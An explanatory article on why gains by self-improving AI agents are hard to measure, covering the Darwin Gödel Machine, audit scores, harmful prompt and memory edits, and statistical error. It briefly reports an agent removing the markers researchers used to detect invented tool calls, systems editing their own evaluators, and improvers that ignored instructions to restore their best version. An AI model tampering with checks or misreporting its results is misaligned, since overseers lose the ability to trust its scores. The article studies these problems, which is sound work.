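# Why it is hard to tell whether a self-improving AI agent has improved

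## How a self-improving agent is built and scored

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes parts of itself, tests the changed version and keeps the changes that score better. Today, such a system is built from a large language model and a harness, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control code that let the model act on files, websites or machines instead of only producing text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model's weights and the structure around them, and defines self-improvement as a lasting change to either that results from the agent's own activity. Changing the harness is usually faster and easier to reverse than changing the weights, which is slow and expensive and affects everything the model does.

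### From proof to measurement

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest version of the idea, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The initial program contains an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It tries candidate rewrites paired with candidate proofs until it proves a "target theorem", which states that running the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then runs the rewrite.

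If the machine leaves its code as it is, the unchanged program goes on searching, so the expected utility of leaving the code alone already includes every better rewrite that the program might find later. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore better than waiting for another one, and Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine cannot adopt an improvement that is only locally good. The proof also accounts for the effects on later rewrites, because a rewrite may replace the proof searcher itself.

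The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and a machine with limited time and memory will fail to prove many more. Some improvements are easy to prove, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make. It is much harder to see how anyone would prove that a language model will fix more software bugs with an extra search tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, where a testing tool tuned to one setup may confuse the agent in another, even though more tools seem helpful. They consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, so they instead test each new version of their agent on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks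 with a rule for scoring the results.

Measurement is an old idea in this field. In the 1990s, as Ren and colleagues recount, the success-story algorithm let a learning system modify its own strategy and undid modifications by backtracking, so as to enforce a long-term acceleration of reward. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to interpret the output and prune what was useless. Measurement matters more for today's agents, because claims that they have improved rest on tests rather than on a proof of the kind Schmidhuber wanted. Such a proof would cover the machine's whole future, while a benchmark score covers only the tasks that somebody ran.

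### One round of the loop

A self-improvement loop begins each round with an incumbent, the current version of the system. An improver, which may be a fixed program, a separate language model or the incumbent itself, proposes changes to it. Each proposed change produces a candidate, which the loop runs on a set of tasks to obtain a development score. A promotion rule then uses this score to determine whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The simplest rule promotes any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. The next round starts from the version that was kept, including any mistaken changes.

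*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) defines a promotion as a true improvement if the new version performs better on the underlying distribution of tasks, and as false if it did better only on the tasks the loop happened to use.

Self-improvement loops differ in what they can change. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates four cases. An agent may correct only its current answer, which leaves the agent itself unchanged for the next task. It may change retained state (weights, prompts, memory, tools or harness code), which carries over to later tasks. It may change the improver, the part that proposes further changes. Or it may change the evaluator, which includes the tests, the judge or the definition of success. A single system can do several of these at once. None of these changes is necessarily an improvement, since an agent can retain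 a useless memory and an improver that can edit itself may make itself worse. When the evaluator changes, scores from before and after the change also no longer measure the same thing.

Chen and colleagues read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 4 of the studies were limited to correcting single answers. In 14, the system changed its own evaluator, scoring rubric or tests.

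### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues built a system with all these parts. It starts from a deliberately simple coding agent, which is a language model with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the code around the model changes. The main experiments ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks.

- SWE-bench gives the agent a Python code repository and the description of a problem reported by its users, and hidden tests decide whether the agent's edits solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had filtered to remove unsolvable tasks.
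- Polyglot sets programming exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, most of which ask for a solution written from scratch in a single file.

The loop keeps an archive of earlier agents rather than a single current agent. In each round, it picks parents from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a feature request for one general improvement. The parent then implements the request in its own code, creating a new agent. The model that diagnoses failures therefore stays fixed, while the agent that writes the changes evolves. Zhang and colleagues state that this design assumes an agent that does better on coding benchmarks should also be better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task.

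When o1 diagnoses a failed SWE-bench task, it also receives the task's hidden tests, which the agent never has while solving it. This matters for the scoring because information from the tests reaches the next candidate. Zhang and colleagues instructed o1 to propose improvements that would help on any repository, and they found no memorised solutions when they inspected the logs and code changes by hand.

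A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, however low its score. About half of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run, 51.3%, kept that basic ability. The score comes in when the loop chooses parents. Each agent that has not yet reached a perfect score gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(r − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where r is its benchmark score as a fraction and n is the number of its working children. The probability of selection is the agent's weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent at 20% gets 0.047, so the loop picks the stronger one about ten times as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight has dropped to 0.05 and the two are nearly level. The formula keeps weak but unexplored agents in play, in case one of them leads somewhere.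 On SWE-bench, the line of descent that ended in the best agent passed through two versions that scored below their parents.

Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the evaluation proceeds in stages. Each agent first attempts 10 tasks to check that it works at all, and those that pass attempt 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. On Polyglot, an agent has to solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to reach a set of 50. As a result, scores in the same archive come from tests of very different lengths, and an agent can reach a longer test through a lucky result on a shorter one.

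Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop with parts of the design removed. The best agents reached these scores on the benchmark subsets used in the search:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
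| No archive, latest working version only | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The evolved agents had gained finer-grained tools for viewing and editing files, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. The leading open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked by April 2025 was designed by people and scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and an estimated $22,000, which partly explains why repeat runs are scarce. For the cheaper Polyglot benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report three runs, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

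Because the search had used so few Polyglot tasks, they also ran the starting agent and the best evolved agent on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. These scores are the most useful in the paper for judging the gain. The evolved agent still more than doubled the starting agent's score, but the gain of 16.5 points was almost a third smaller than the 24-point gain on the search tasks.

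### True performance, development score and audit

A little notation makes it easier to say what happened there. Chen and colleagues write u(c) for the true performance of a system c: its expected score over the whole range of tasks that the claim is about, under a fixed evaluation budget. No finite test shows u directly. The loop works with the development score

r(c) = u(c) + e(c)

where e(c) is the development error, whatever separates the score from the truth. When the loop compares a candidate c with an incumbent i, the difference in scores has two parts:

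r(c) − r(i) = [u(c) − u(i)] + [e(c) − e(i)]

The loop compares agents only by their measured scores, each of which is the sum of true performance and measurement error. If a candidate is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent but its error is 5 points more favourable, it will score 3 points higher, and a rule that promotes the higher-scoring agent will promote it.

An audit is a measurement that played no part in choosing what to keep. Its score is u(c) + a(c), where a(c) is the audit's own error. An audit is useful because this error should be unrelated to the loop's choices, so that on average it favours neither the winner nor the starting point. Chen and colleagues ask for two kinds of independence. The tasks should be held out, which means that nobody has used them to select a change, a checkpoint or a setting, and the grader should not share the systematic errors of whatever graded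 the candidates during development. If a researcher runs the final benchmark on ten saved versions and reports the best, the result is another development score, because the benchmark was used to choose the version. The notation also assumes that the development and audit scores are on the same scale. If they are not, subtracting one gain from the other tells us little.

On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 14.0% on the search tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark, while the evolved agent scored 38.0% on the search tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gap is much larger for the evolved agent, which the loop had picked for its high score, as one would expect if selection favoured a large e. This evidence is only suggestive, because each of the 50 search tasks is worth 2 points, so the 7.3-point gap amounts to fewer than four tasks. The full benchmark is also only a partial check, because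 it includes the search tasks. The 50.0% on SWE-bench comes from tasks that the loop used. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains transfer to other models, programming languages and benchmarks.

Many studies do not report an audit on properly held-out tasks. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues coded, 81 report some evaluation beyond the development tasks, but only 54 (60%) report evaluation on tasks that played no part in selection. The true share is probably lower. An AI assistant proposed most of the codes, and when a human coder also read a random sample of the studies, with a third reader settling disagreements, the share in that sample was 45%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that the loops' own estimates of their progress were too high, in experiments with Qwen models and in two established prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. It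 recommends publishing a held-out score and its standard error next to the score used for selection.

The error e has several sources, and a remedy for one may not reduce another. Chance always contributes. Language models sample their outputs at random, so the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, and its score also depends on which tasks are in the sample. More tasks and more repetitions reduce this random error. Selection turns it into an upward bias, because a loop that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to keep lucky ones, and the bias grows with the number of candidates scored.

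If a model judge scores long answers higher, e rises for every candidate that writes more, and a fresh set of tasks graded by the same judge will reproduce the inflated score. An agent that can access the test may also raise e without gaining ability. This happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent removed the markers that the researchers used to detect invented tool calls. The benchmark itself may have faulty answer keys or include tasks that the model saw in training. Zhang and colleagues think models have probably been trained on SWE-bench. An audit on other tasks from a flawed benchmark can have the same flaws, which make e and a wrong in the same direction.

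## Why edits to prompts and memory can make an agent worse

Errors in the score are only part of the difficulty. An edit can also lower the agent's true performance, and an agent that has taken in many edits may be worse than one of its own earlier versions. Researchers call such progress non-monotonic, which means that it goes down as well as up. They use the word for three different things:

- A single edit helps on some tasks and breaks others.
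- A run of edits raises performance to a peak, and later edits lower it.
- New skills displace old ones, so the agent improves on recent tasks and gets worse at earlier ones.

### One edit repairs some tasks and breaks others

When an improver changes a prompt, the new text usually reaches the model on every task, including the ones that the agent already solved. On a fixed set of N tasks, the score therefore changes by

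Δ = (tasks repaired − tasks broken) / N

where a repaired task is one that the incumbent failed and the candidate solves, and a broken task is the reverse. The score shows only the difference between the two. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, recovered both numbers from the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks and broke about 6 of the 58 that parent and child had both attempted. Over 39 edits the average change was a gain of 1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Some of these changed outcomes are random variation between runs, since each agent was scored only once.

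An edit can also achieve its aim and still damage the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes bases an edit on a goal its designers wrote, rather than on a failed task. One such goal is to stop running out of context, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Only 18% of attempts with this goal produced an agent that worked well enough to reach the longer test, compared with 40% of other attempts. The agents with this goal that reached the test all hit the context limit less often than their parents.

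A higher average can hide a large loss on one kind of task. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, tested how well language models can improve a harness. One model acts as the improver and edits the harness, while a second model, whose weights stay fixed, uses that harness to do the tasks. The tasks cover search, office work and general agent work. The improver sees scores on 160 development tasks, and the final harness then runs on 448 held-out tasks. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max edited the harness around GLM-5.2, with these results on the held-out tasks:

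| Task type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 18.0 | 38.3 |
| Office | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| General | 73.4 | 46.9 |
| Overall | 38.0 | 42.7 |

The overall score rose even though the general score fell by more than a third, because general tasks count for a fifth of the overall score. The loss was avoidable, since the general score rose to 80.3 and the overall score to 48.4 when GLM-5.2 edited the harness instead.

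### Two good edits can be bad together

Edits can also interfere with each other. Suppose that an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and that an improver proposes two new rules for its prompt. One rule tells the agent to check every step with an extra tool call. The other tells it to give an answer after at most eight tool calls. Each rule raises the score when it is the only change:

| Version | Repaired | Broken | Solved |
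|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | – | – | 60 |
| Checking rule only | 10 | 4 | 66 |
| Call limit only | 8 | 3 | 65 |
| Both rules | 8 | 16 | 52 |

If the effects simply added up, the agent with both rules would solve 60 + 6 + 5 = 71 tasks. Instead the checks use up the eight calls. Seven of the checking rule's ten repairs disappear because the agent has no calls left to act on what it finds. Three of the limit's eight repairs disappear because the checks crowd out the work itself. Another nine tasks, which all the other versions solved, now fail because the agent stops halfway. These 19 lost tasks are the interaction between the two edits, which we can calculate from the four scores:

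s(both) − s(first) − s(second) + s(neither) = 52 − 66 − 65 + 60 = −19

A loop that tests one change at a time would catch this. After promoting the checking rule, it would test the call limit on top of it and reject the limit because the score fell from 66 to 52. A loop would miss the harm if it scored each rule against the same incumbent and then merged the two winners without testing them together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 edits make 190 pairs, before counting larger groups. The order of testing also matters, because a loop that tried the call limit first would promote it, reject the checking rule and finish at 65 instead of 66.

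Keeping instructions for different types of task separate is one way to avoid such conflicts. In Huang and colleagues' best run, GPT-5.6 Sol built a router that gives each type of task its own prompts and tools. A rule about web searches then never affects an office task, although two rules for the same type of task can still conflict. Huang and colleagues consider the router a weakness because the model separated the tasks instead of finding mechanisms that work for all of them.

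### How an edit does its damage

An edit can make an agent worse by creating a conflict between instructions or by adding a broad rule in response to a single failure. Suppose a customer-service agent books the wrong date, and the improver adds an instruction to confirm every detail before acting. If mistakes of this kind cause 2 failures in 100 tasks, the rule can fix at most 2. But it applies to all 100 tasks, and if it makes the agent fail one in ten of the 60 it used to solve, it causes 6 new failures. The improver wrote the rule after seeing only the original failure, without seeing any of the successful tasks the rule would affect.

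*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process in an agent that rewrote its own workflow, the sequence of steps and prompts it follows. After failures on long tasks, the optimiser often added validation steps. Each addition was reasonable, because one malformed intermediate result can ruin a long task. But as the additions accumulated, the workflow became so defensive that it rejected valid actions that were only slightly unusual and ended conversations the agent could still have rescued.

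The exact wording of an instruction can matter as much as its content. In a controlled experiment by Rong He, small open models revised their own instructions after seeing a failure. When the original instructions contained no planted mistakes, repairs aimed at that failure lowered the overall score. Most of the drop came from revisions that rewrote the line controlling the length and format of the response. That line affects every answer, so rewording it to fix one task can harm unrelated ones. A length limit may cut off the reasoning that a harder question needs, and a new format may prevent the program that looks for the answer from finding a correct one. The same kind of repair raised the score when the instructions contained planted wrong rules, because many failures then shared a cause that an edit could remove.

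Memory adds the risk of losing detail. Some agents keep a document of notes on what has worked and what has failed, and a language model rewrites the whole document after each step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, found that a model may suddenly replace a long document with a short summary, which they call context collapse. (This is Qizheng Zhang's group, not the team that built the Darwin Gödel Machine.) They observed it with an existing memory method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday applications such as email through code:

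| Point in the run | Length of the notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | 63.7% |
| Step 60 | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61 | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

In one case, a single rewrite removed more than 99% of an agent's notes, and accuracy fell by 9.6 points. This left the agent 6.6 points below its score with no notes at all, so the summary apparently did harm. One case does not show how often such collapses happen, but the cause is easy to see. If each rewrite replaces the only copy, later rewrites cannot recover what the model leaves out.

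Qizheng Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called ACE, which stores the notes as separate items. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. After a task, a model writes a few new or corrected items, and ordinary code merges them into the collection, so no model rewrites the whole collection. A further step removes near-duplicates. ACE beat the methods they compared it with by an average of 10.6% on AppWorld, an agent benchmark, and 8.6% on two financial benchmarks.

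Keeping notes as separate items prevents a sudden collapse but not interference. ACE can merge several sets of new items in parallel, and two items that each help alone may conflict, as the two rules in the example did. In its online mode, the agent updates its notes after each question and uses them on the next one without a promotion test.

### Whether failures steer the edits

Rong He used the Darwin Gödel Machine to test the natural assumption that an improver shown a failure will fix it, and that its edits therefore tend to help. When the loop starts from a failed task, it picks that task at random from those the parent failed, so the chosen failure is no easier to repair, on average, than the parent's other failures. If the feedback steers the edit, the new agent should repair the chosen failure more often than the rest.

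The logs contain 145 edits that allow this comparison, from six runs on SWE-bench and Polyglot. The new agents repaired the chosen failure in 12 cases, fewer than the 16.4 expected if the choice made no difference. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen failures and 11.6% for the others, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference (chosen minus others) runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. The study was large enough that, by He's calculation, it had an 89% chance of detecting a real advantage of 8 points.

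The edits may still have been useful. They were meant to be general improvements, and an edit that fixed all failures equally well would do no better on the chosen failure than on the others. The logs contain signs of such edits. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting a whole file.

The best score rose from 20% to 50%, and selection alone can produce a rise like that even when edits are about as likely to hurt as to help. Rong He simulated the search with edits whose true effect averaged zero, taking the spread of effects and the share of working agents from the logs. The best score in the simulated runs had a median of 51%. Without an archive, the simulated median was 24%, close to the real result. Selection may not be the actual explanation, because the simulation took its settings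 from the same runs it was meant to reproduce.

Feedback can steer edits in other conditions. In another of He's experiments, Qwen3-4B repaired the target failure 20 percentage points more often when given feedback about that failure than when given feedback about another failure of the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. But repairing the target did not reliably raise the score on held-out questions. Held-out scores rose mostly where failures had an identifiable cause that an edit could remove, such as a planted error or a faulty connection to a tool. Repairing a target failure is therefore little evidence that the agent has improved at the rest of its work.

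### Runs that peak and then decline

An agent that starts with a bare harness has obvious improvements to make, such as adding a search tool or a way to read files. Later edits are harder to get right, and there is more that they can break. Huang and colleagues call this early saturation. They had nine models edit a harness that started with little more than a shell, for up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours, and all nine improved it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash doing the tasks, the starting harness scored 29.7 on the held-out tasks and the improved ones scored between 35.9 and 46.3. A combination of harnesses designed by people scored 47.5.

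Huang and colleagues followed three of the lower-scoring improvers round by round on the development tasks:

- Qwen3.6-27B raised the score from 33.0 to 49.7 by round 10. It then changed several parts at once, and in round 15 a faulty checking component crashed 159 of the 160 tasks, which brought the score down to 0.3. Its repairs brought the score back only to 45.4.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 46.5 in round 3. Its next seven versions scored between 35.9 and 43.0, and it finished at 42.6 after mostly adjusting prompts, filters and rules for when to stop.
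- Kimi K2.7 Code reached 45.9 in round 13 and then tried seven more changes, none of which helped.

A bad edit clearly caused the crash. The cause of the smaller declines is less certain, because Huang and colleagues ran each improver only once, and scores for identical versions of Qwen's harness differed by up to 2.2 points. Further editing does not always hurt. When they raised the time budget for Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 in steps from 24 to 48 hours and increased the number of rounds accordingly, the final held-out score rose at each step.

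Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *DataFoundry* that results peaked after two rounds of revision. Their system improves a pipeline that turns documents such as textbooks into training examples for another model. In each round, the pipeline produces a small pilot batch, a coding agent judges its quality, and the system revises the pipeline to fix any faults. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained with the resulting finance data averaged 66.1 on three finance benchmarks, compared with 57.8 when trained on general instruction data alone. More rounds lowered the results in both mathematics and finance. Yang and colleagues set the limit at two because the assessments of the pilot batches usually began to worsen after that. The decline occurred even though they applied each round's corrections to the original pipeline, instead of letting changes accumulate, to prevent uncontrolled drift.

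In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to improve a separate model by designing its training data, on each of six benchmarks. An agent could propose a dataset, see how the trained model scored and try again, within 16 hours and $500 of training costs. Of the 24 runs, 23 continued after reaching their best score. The last attempt scored below the best in 18 of these (78%) and equalled it in the other 5.

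Much of this result follows from the definition, so it is weaker evidence that later edits do harm than it sounds. No attempt can score above the best in its own run, so a search that continues past its peak can only tie or end lower. A better comparison is with attempts in random order. The median run had 4.5 scored attempts, so in random order the last would hold the top score in roughly a quarter of runs. It did so in 6 of 24, counting ties. Meng and colleagues also report that a later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs, while random order would produce that in about three quarters of runs, or 18. These results suggest that the agents often learned little from feedback, but they do not show that the feedback made the agents worse.

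Each attempt in this benchmark also starts training from the same original model, so damage from one attempt cannot carry over to the next through the weights. The decline is in the quality of the agent's proposals. Some runs also show that continuing can help. On AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts, then jumped to 55%.

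Meng and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which Kimi K2.6 was both the model that designed the data and the model that trained on it. Before any training, the model scored 33% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. Over the run, the score of the trained versions rose from 8% to 22%. Someone who saw only the scores after training would conclude that the system was improving, although every trained version scored lower than the original model. The attempt that reached 22% had hardly changed the model, since it trained for one step on one very short example. An 11-point drop is odd after so small a change, so part of it may come from the way the trained versions were run and not from the training.

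The Clinical Augmented Intelligence Group (CLAI) at Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital built a system whose performance rose and fell repeatedly as it rewrote its own prompts for finding symptoms in clinical text. CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes tests on three symptoms: shortness of breath (present in 23% of the patients), chest pain (12%) and brain fog after COVID (3%). Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system finds, swung between 1.0 and 0.0 from one version to the next, and the swings were worse for rarer symptoms.

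For brain fog, one version was 95% accurate but found no cases. Accuracy can stay high despite such a failure because most patients don't have the symptom. A system that always answers "no" would be right for about 97% of patients, so this version was probably also raising some false alarms. The swings are also a form of interference. A prompt that makes the system more cautious reduces false alarms but misses true cases, and the next prompt overcorrects, while overall accuracy barely changes.

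### New skills that displace old ones

A loop can also improve steadily on the tasks it currently sees and lose ability on those it saw before. Yu and colleagues call this capability erosion. They consider an agent that meets one group of tasks after another and write Lₜ for its expected loss on the group at stage t, so a lower value is better. L₍<ₜ₎ is a weighted average of the losses on all earlier groups. If R is the agent's changeable part, such as its workflow, skills, memory or weights, then erosion occurs when

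L₍<ₜ₎(Rₜ) > L₍<ₜ₎(Rₜ₋₁)

In words, the agent does worse on earlier tasks after the update than it did before. Updating the agent only to lower Lₜ does nothing to prevent this.

Yu and colleagues also derive how large the loss should be when the update is a small step of size η. Suppose that the agent is already as good as it can locally be on the earlier tasks. Then the loss on those tasks increases by approximately

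(η² / 2) gᵀHg

where g is the gradient of the loss on the new tasks, which sets the direction of the step, and H measures how sharply the loss on the earlier tasks rises in each direction. A step does little harm if it changes things that the earlier tasks hardly depend on, and more harm if both groups depend on the same things. The derivation assumes smooth changes to continuous quantities, so it fits model weights. For prompts and memories it is an analogy, because deleting one sentence can have a large effect at once.

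Yu and colleagues tested the idea on workflows with τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They built a workflow on the simpler tasks, then let two copies of it evolve on the complex ones. One copy could change freely. The other received reminders of the starting workflow's goals, output rules and safeguards, which were meant to discourage disruptive rewrites. With GPT-5.1 as the optimiser, the free copy finished at 41.8% on the simple tasks and the constrained copy at 52.8%. On the complex tasks, the free copy scored 23.9% and the constrained copy 33.4%. With GPT-5 nano, the gap on the simple tasks was 8.9 points.

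These scores compare two workflows after evolution, so they do not show how far either fell from the starting workflow. They do show that protecting old abilities need not make an agent worse at new ones. In the free copy, the validation steps that had accumulated for difficult tasks seem to have hurt both old and new abilities. Yu and colleagues found that when an agent with room for only a limited number of skills moved from geometry problems to number theory, new skills overwrote useful geometry skills.

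An agent can get worse at old tasks even if nothing overwrites its skills. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) has 17 sequences in which a harness grows over three to six stages. Each stage adds tools, written procedures or specialist agents, starting with those the tasks need most often, and removes none. In one part of the study, agents start each stage with no memory and unchanged weights. They still have everything they needed for earlier tasks, but must find it among more alternatives.

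Performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% as the agent gained tools, by 13.8% as it gained procedures and by 46.4% as it gained specialist agents. The last figure is uncertain, because Salesforce Research's project page for *EvoHarnessBench* gives the largest loss as 34.7%. Additional specialists may be especially hard to handle because the lead agent has no tools of its own in that setting. It has to pick the right specialists, divide the work and combine the results, and each step gets harder as the pool grows.

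In these sequences the researchers, not the agent, enlarged the harness. The results still matter for agents that enlarge their own harnesses, because a loop that keeps adding useful tools or notes creates a similarly large set of alternatives. This limits the benefit of storing notes as separate items, as ACE does. A rewrite can lose old notes, but they can also become hard to find as the collection grows.

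Ke and colleagues let agents learn as their harness grew. The gains varied with the stage, the type of addition and the environment. Agents using the methods that best preserved old abilities sometimes learned new ones less well. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long streams of related tasks, reports that updates to memory and other lasting state do not necessarily improve later performance.

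### Returning to the best version

A loop need not keep a harmful edit. It can save every version and return to an earlier one, in which case the bad edit wastes time and money but does not lower performance permanently. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive for this purpose, and other loops use rollback, which restores the previous version if the new one performs poorly. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) describes a ten-round run that compared each new version with the best one so far on validation tasks and rolled back several of the rounds.

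The clinical study by CLAI offers some support for this approach. The group first tried a guiding agent that watched the process and corrected it when it went wrong. This made the swings larger, since each correction overshot. The group then tried a selector agent that waited until the process had ended and chose the best version. With the selector, the system beat word lists written by experts by 331% for brain fog and by 7% for chest pain. A relative gain of 331% is easier to reach when the baseline is low, as it may well be for brain fog, which only 3% of patients have.

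None of this works unless the loop can identify its best version. Huang and colleagues instructed the improvers in their study to restore their best version before finishing. Kimi K2.7 Code did so. Qwen3.6-27B attributed most of its 4.3-point decline to noise and submitted its latest version without using its two remaining rounds to retest an earlier one. DeepSeek V4 Pro dismissed its best result as an outlier without repeating the test, and submitted a version that had scored 3.9 points lower.

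Despite Kimi's better discipline, its harness scored 38.7 on the held-out tasks, compared with 39.4 for Qwen's and 39.1 for DeepSeek's. The three models wrote different harnesses, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of rollback in general. But it shows that the version with the higher development score is not always the better one. Relying on that score can also leave an agent worse than when it started. In the study by Meng and colleagues, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 chose a model that had scored 64% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In the official evaluation, that model scored 52% on the same questions, while the untrained model scored 61%. Some of the drop from 64% to 52% probably comes from picking the version with the highest score.

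Identifying the best version also requires deciding what it should be best at. For someone who mainly needs general tasks done, the original harness around GLM-5.2 was far better than the one that Qwen3.7-Max produced, even though the original had a lower overall score. Similarly, a loop that scores only recent tasks may return to the version that is best at those tasks but has forgotten the most about earlier ones.

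Keeping old tasks in the test set makes such losses visible, but requires more testing as the agent takes on more work. Chen and colleagues similarly ask researchers who claim that gains accumulate to provide an audited score for every retained round on the same set of tasks. A single audit at the end can show that the final version beats the first, but not whether a version in between was better than both.

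Even a correct record can go out of date. Ke and colleagues point out that notes and prompts an agent wrote for a small harness may mislead it once new tools arrive. The version that was best last month may therefore not be the best with today's tools, and a loop would have to retest it before returning to it.

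## How much of a measured gain is chance

A loop can return to its best version only if it can distinguish a real drop in the score from a random one. Two improvers in the study by Huang and colleagues dismissed surprising scores as chance without retesting. Whether they were right depends on how much an unchanged agent's score varies between tests.

### Sources of variation

Scores vary for several reasons:

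- **Tasks.** Another sample of tasks would be a little easier or harder.
- **Sampling.** A language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random.
- **Environment.** Websites load slowly, tools time out and outside services return different results.
- **Task order.** An agent with a memory meets each task with whatever the earlier tasks left there.
- **The loop's path.** A lucky or unlucky early edit shapes all the later ones, so two runs of the same loop can end with different agents.

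*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also counts the scoring function among the sources of randomness.

Scoring one finished agent ten times shows how much its score varies from test to test. Running the whole self-improvement loop ten times produces ten agents, and the spread of their scores also reflects luck during the search. Repeated scoring is enough for someone who only wants to use the finished agent, but showing that the loop itself works requires running it repeatedly.

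### The standard error of a score

Suppose that an agent attempts n tasks once each and passes a fraction p of them. The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the agent's true performance:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score near 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% is compatible with true performance anywhere from 43% to 57%. If two agents attempt separate sets of 200 tasks, the squares of their standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is 5 points. A candidate that scores 54% against an incumbent's 50% is then less than one standard error ahead.

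The formula assumes the tasks are independent. Twenty tasks from one code repository may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide less information than twenty unrelated tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

More attempts at the same tasks reduce only part of the error. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task i, the variance of a single result splits into two parts:

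p(1 − p) = variance of pᵢ across tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variance from the choice of tasks data noise and the variance from the model's sampling prediction noise. Both can be estimated for one agent from results in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). Ye, Li and colleagues ran a web-browsing agent without a memory three times on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. It passed 54.8% of the tasks on average, 65.4% at least once and 43.3% all three times, so 22.1% of the tasks had mixed results. If the agent passes task i with probability pᵢ, three attempts give mixed results with probability 3pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Prediction noise is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so it is estimated at 0.221 / 3 = 0.074, or about 30% of the total variance of 0.248. The rest is data noise, which remains however often the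 agent repeats the same tasks. On 200 such tasks, unlimited repetition would therefore reduce the standard error only from 3.5 to 2.9 points.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If both agents attempt the same tasks, much of the data noise cancels out, because a hard task is usually hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. With pass-or-fail tasks, the gain depends only on the b tasks that the candidate repairs and the c tasks that it breaks. For small gains, its standard error is approximately

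SE = √(b + c) / n

If two versions of an agent run on the same 200 tasks and their results differ on 40 of them (20%), the standard error of the measured gain is 3.2 points. It would be 5 points if each version ran on a separate set of 200 tasks.

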